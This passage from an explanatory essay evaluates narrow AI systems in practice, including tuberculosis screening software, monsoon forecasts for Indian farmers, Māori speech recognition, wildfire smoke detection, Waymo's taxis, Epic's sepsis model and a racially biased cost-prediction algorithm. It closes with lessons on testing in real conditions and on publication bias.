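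The 50% figure is uncertain because the doctors had laboratory confirmation for only 24 of the 116 cases. Some of the patients the software "missed" may not have had tuberculosis. The clinic also had practical problems, and only 238 of its 487 new patients got an X-ray that the software could read.

The Kampala figures depend on an assumed rate of tuberculosis among people with scores below 0.1, because Sung and colleagues didn't ask them for sputum. Their main estimate was 0.1%. If the true share was 0.3%, the lower threshold caught only 74.5% of cases instead of 89.9%. Tuberculosis was so rare in the study that a difference of fewer than 90 cases among the nearly 44,000 people with such low scores was enough to change the result this much.

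*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa with a product called CAD4TB. Because the researchers were checking, they noticed that the scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment, an ordinary case of distribution shift, and they had to set new thresholds early in the trial.

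The trial compared two ways of using the software. In one, everyone who scored above a threshold had the laboratory test. In the other, people with intermediate scores first had a cheap blood test for inflammation, which the researchers hoped would save money. At least one method detected tuberculosis in 73 people. The software alone detected 69 of them, and the combination detected 60. The software alone also cost less per case, at $5,454 compared with $7,486. Giving everyone the laboratory test would have found more cases, at an estimated $6,961 each.

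The trial had no group in which radiologists read the X-rays, so it doesn't show whether the software was better than people. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a study from Yichang, China, does make this comparison. The software flagged 229 of 273 confirmed cases, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70. But the researchers ran the software on old X-rays, so nobody knows how many patients would have been treated sooner.

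### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Indian farmers need to know when the rainy season will start, because seeds planted after a brief early shower may die in the dry spell that follows. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues describe how they built the system behind these forecasts.

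*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how a team chose the two AI weather models it used, with a benchmark built around farmers' decisions. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from data, while Google's NGCM combines neural networks with equations for the physics of the atmosphere.

Forecasters usually compare a new forecast with the historical average. Aitken and colleagues thought this was too easy, because farmers know whether the rains have already started. Suppose pₖ is the share of past years in which the rains began in week k. If they haven't begun by the start of week w, the chance that they will begin that week is

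pᵥᵥ / (pᵥᵥ + the sum of p for all later weeks)

where pᵥᵥ is the share for week w. In one region, the historical average gives a 9% chance of the rains starting in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by then, the chance is 42%. The two figures imply that the rains were still to come on that date in only about a fifth of past years (0.09 / 0.42 ≈ 21%).

The researchers called this the "evolving-expectations" model and refused to send out any forecast that couldn't beat it. The AI models alone did not beat it at the longer lead times. NGCM's forecasts were also overconfident. The start of the season was also hard to predict because, by definition, no long dry spell can follow it within 30 days. To predict it a month ahead, a model would need to forecast rainfall for 60 days, which current AI models can't do with any skill.

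The team therefore combined the AI forecasts with the statistical model. When the AI models predicted a wet spell, the combined system gave that prediction more weight at times of year when wet spells usually last. It also weighted the AI models more heavily in forecasts for the next week than in forecasts for a month ahead.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, among other metrics. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If the rains come in a given week, a forecast of 42% for that week scores 0.34 and one of 9% scores 0.83.

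For 2000 to 2024, the combined system's one-week forecasts scored about 15% better than those of the evolving-expectations model. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but remained for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. On data from 1965 to 1978, which the team had not used to choose the model, the advantage was smaller and remained only up to three weeks ahead.

The results for 2025 are especially useful because the team published each forecast when it was made, so nobody could adjust it afterwards. The monsoon paused unexpectedly that year, and the system's Brier score was about 20% better than the historical average's. However, the result covers only one season, the researchers evaluated their own system, and the historical average is an easier benchmark than the one they recommend.

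The farmers received probabilities rather than instructions. A 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too risky for a family that lives entirely from its crops, but acceptable to a family with another income. The forecaster doesn't know which families have another income, so the farmers decide for themselves.

None of these scores measure whether farmers gained anything. Aitken and colleagues argue that harvests from one season can't show this either, because a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a smaller average harvest in exchange for less risk. They would rather measure whether farmers change their decisions. That measure is useful only if farmers understand the forecast, since a farmer who misread it might also change plans. The team used focus groups to make the messages easier to understand.

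India's weather office has since launched its own forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the forecast combines conventional models with AI and covers 3,196 local areas. The responsible minister said at the launch that its error was four days, but this is not a result from the field.

### Speech recognition for Māori

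Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech recogniser to transcribe its recordings and help people learn the language. In 2018, the broadcaster asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. OpenAI trained the first version of its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio, though that covered almost a hundred languages.

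According to Nvidia, whose software and chips Te Hiku used, the recogniser later reached 92% accuracy on Māori and 82% on speech that mixes Māori with English. These figures come from the developers and their supplier, and there seems to be no published independent trial. An average of 92% also doesn't show whether the recogniser ever invents sentences or how well it handles older speakers and regional accents.

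The clearer benefit is control over the data. Gebru says people were excited to take part because they wanted to revive their language. When an American company asked to license the recordings, Te Hiku refused, saying its work must serve Māori people first. It also objected to buying back, as a service, a language that earlier generations had been beaten for speaking. A general-purpose model might eventually transcribe Māori more accurately, but it wouldn't give Te Hiku this control.

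### Smoke on camera

Wildfires are easiest to put out when they are small. The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,000 cameras, and software searches their pictures for smoke. When it finds some, staff at a fire command centre look at the picture and decide whether to send a crew. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that in the first two months of a pilot, the software spotted 77 fires before anyone phoned the emergency services.

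This shows that the software can be useful, but measuring its accuracy would also require the number of fires it missed and the number of false alarms it raised. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms because the cameras take so many pictures. If a camera takes one every 30 seconds and the software raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, that is about three false alarms a day, or almost 2,900 across a thousand cameras. Staff who have to check that many will probably start to ignore them.

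Smoke detection was also one of three tasks in the Frugal AI Challenge, a competition linked to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The other two were recognising chainsaws in forest recordings and spotting false claims about climate change. The organisers measured both the accuracy and the energy use of each entry. The smoke pictures came from Pyronear, a French volunteer group that builds inexpensive detection systems.

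Energy is a practical limit in fire detection, because a camera on a remote tower may depend on a solar panel and a weak connection. The competition used stored pictures, so a field trial would still have to measure how long a fire burns before the alarm and how many false alarms each camera raises.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars drive only in areas the company has mapped and tested. Remote staff can advise the driving software in unclear situations, but they don't normally steer the car.

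Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over their first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the comparison depends on adjustments for the roads people drive on and the crashes they don't report. The differences are so large that errors in these adjustments are unlikely to explain them.

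The comparison is of little use for judging the risk of death. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of human driving.

Waymo has also had to recall its software several times:

- In February 2024, it recalled 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software misjudged where it would go.
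- In June 2024, it recalled 672 cars after one drove into a utility pole.
- In May 2025, it recalled about 1,200 cars because the software could fail to avoid gates and chains.
- In December 2025, it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

These recalls are compatible with a good crash record, because a car can pass many stopped school buses illegally without hitting anyone. Crash statistics may therefore not reveal the fault until a child is hurt. In Austin, Texas, the school district noticed it on recordings from its buses. Because the cars share a program, they can all have the same fault at once, but Waymo can also correct it in all of them with one update.

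### Which of these were small or frugal?

All the systems above had a limited task, but they differ a lot in size and cost.

| System | Small model? | Frugal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reading in MASAI | Probably | Not by design, though it saves radiologists' time |
| Tuberculosis detection | Yes | Partly: it is cheap to use, and researchers compared it with alternatives |
| Monsoon forecasts | Yes: each AI model can run on a single chip | Largely: the team reused existing models and tested them against simple statistics |
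| Māori speech recognition | Probably | Yes in its use of data |
| Smoke detection | Yes for cheap camera systems such as Pyronear's | Yes for the challenge, which scored energy use |
| Waymo | No | No |

*Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* notes that the tuberculosis software can run on a local server without an internet connection. This makes it practical for rural clinics. Waymo's cars, by contrast, carry powerful computers, cameras, radar and laser sensors, and investors put $5.6 billion into the company in a single funding round in 2024. Waymo's record is therefore evidence for limiting a system's task and testing it thoroughly, but not for small models or cheap development.

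### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

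*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm for 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

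Epic's model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases, while flagging the same share of patients at random would have caught 18%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

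The main cause was that Epic had developed the model with data from three health systems and sold it to many others without showing that it worked there. The model's design made the problem worse. Epic had defined sepsis partly through billing codes, which don't reliably show when a patient became ill. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

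A test before deployment would almost certainly have caught the problem. A hospital can run such a model without showing anyone the alarms, then compare its scores with what happened to the patients. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% with a margin of error of about six percentage points, so one month of testing would have shown that the model missed most cases.

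Epic disputed the study but later changed the model. STAT News reported in October 2022 that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main causes of the earlier model's problems, but each hospital then has to test its retrained model.

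### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complicated illnesses. Many systems chose these patients using an algorithm that predicted how much each person's care would cost the following year. This seemed reasonable because sick people's care usually costs more.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm's scores for about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

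The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The difference arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Some Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor, and others trusted their doctors less or received less treatment from them. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will reproduce these disparities. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and the researchers calculated that this share would be 46.5% if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying.

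The algorithm was trained on the wrong target, using cost as a measure of need. The hospital already had the records to test for this before deployment, and could have caught the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health separately for each group, but only if someone had asked whether cost was a good measure of need. A larger test set or more hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm did exactly what its developers had trained it to do.

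The problem was also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. Having a single defined output made the problem easier to diagnose and fix, which supports the argument for narrow models. But the narrow design hadn't prevented the harm, and health systems were using such algorithms for an estimated 200 million people a year.

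### What do the successful projects have in common?

The projects with the strongest evidence had a stated operating domain. MASAI's researchers specified which women would be screened, which machines would be used and what the radiologists would do, and Waymo specifies which streets its cars can drive on. The tuberculosis studies show why the domain has to be described in detail. "Adults who need a chest X-ray" includes both healthy people at a market in Uganda and very ill people at an HIV clinic in Maputo, and the same threshold doesn't suit both groups.

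Researchers also tested the best-supported systems on new cases in real conditions. MASAI was a randomised trial. The monsoon team made its 2025 forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. That is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because there was no comparison group of farmers, but much stronger evidence than a test on old data. Hospitals adopted Epic's model without independent tests of this kind.

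Monitoring after release matters because conditions change and some faults are rare. Test plans probably gave little attention to situations like the towed pickup and the stopped school buses, but Waymo has to report crashes to the federal regulator, and outsiders can watch its cars. Errors in a hospital's risk score are harder for outsiders to see, and a patient who doesn't get extra care will rarely find out that an algorithm ranked them too low.

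The published record probably makes narrow models look better than they are. Companies advertise their successes and quietly drop projects that fail. Suppose 30 out of 100 projects succeed, and their developers publish 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Readers will see 24 successes and 7 failures and may conclude that 77% of such projects work, when the true figure is 30%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

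Researchers exposed the Epic and cost-prediction failures because they had access to the hospitals' records and decided to check. Many hospitals have no researchers to do this. Sánchez found no eligible study from Latin America, where hospitals usually import AI tools without evaluating them locally.

Registering a trial before it starts reduces this problem, because others can then see that it took place and ask for the results. MASAI and the tuberculosis trial in Lesotho and South Africa were both registered in advance. Reither and colleagues had expected the additional blood test to save money without missing more cases, and they published the result even though it did neither.
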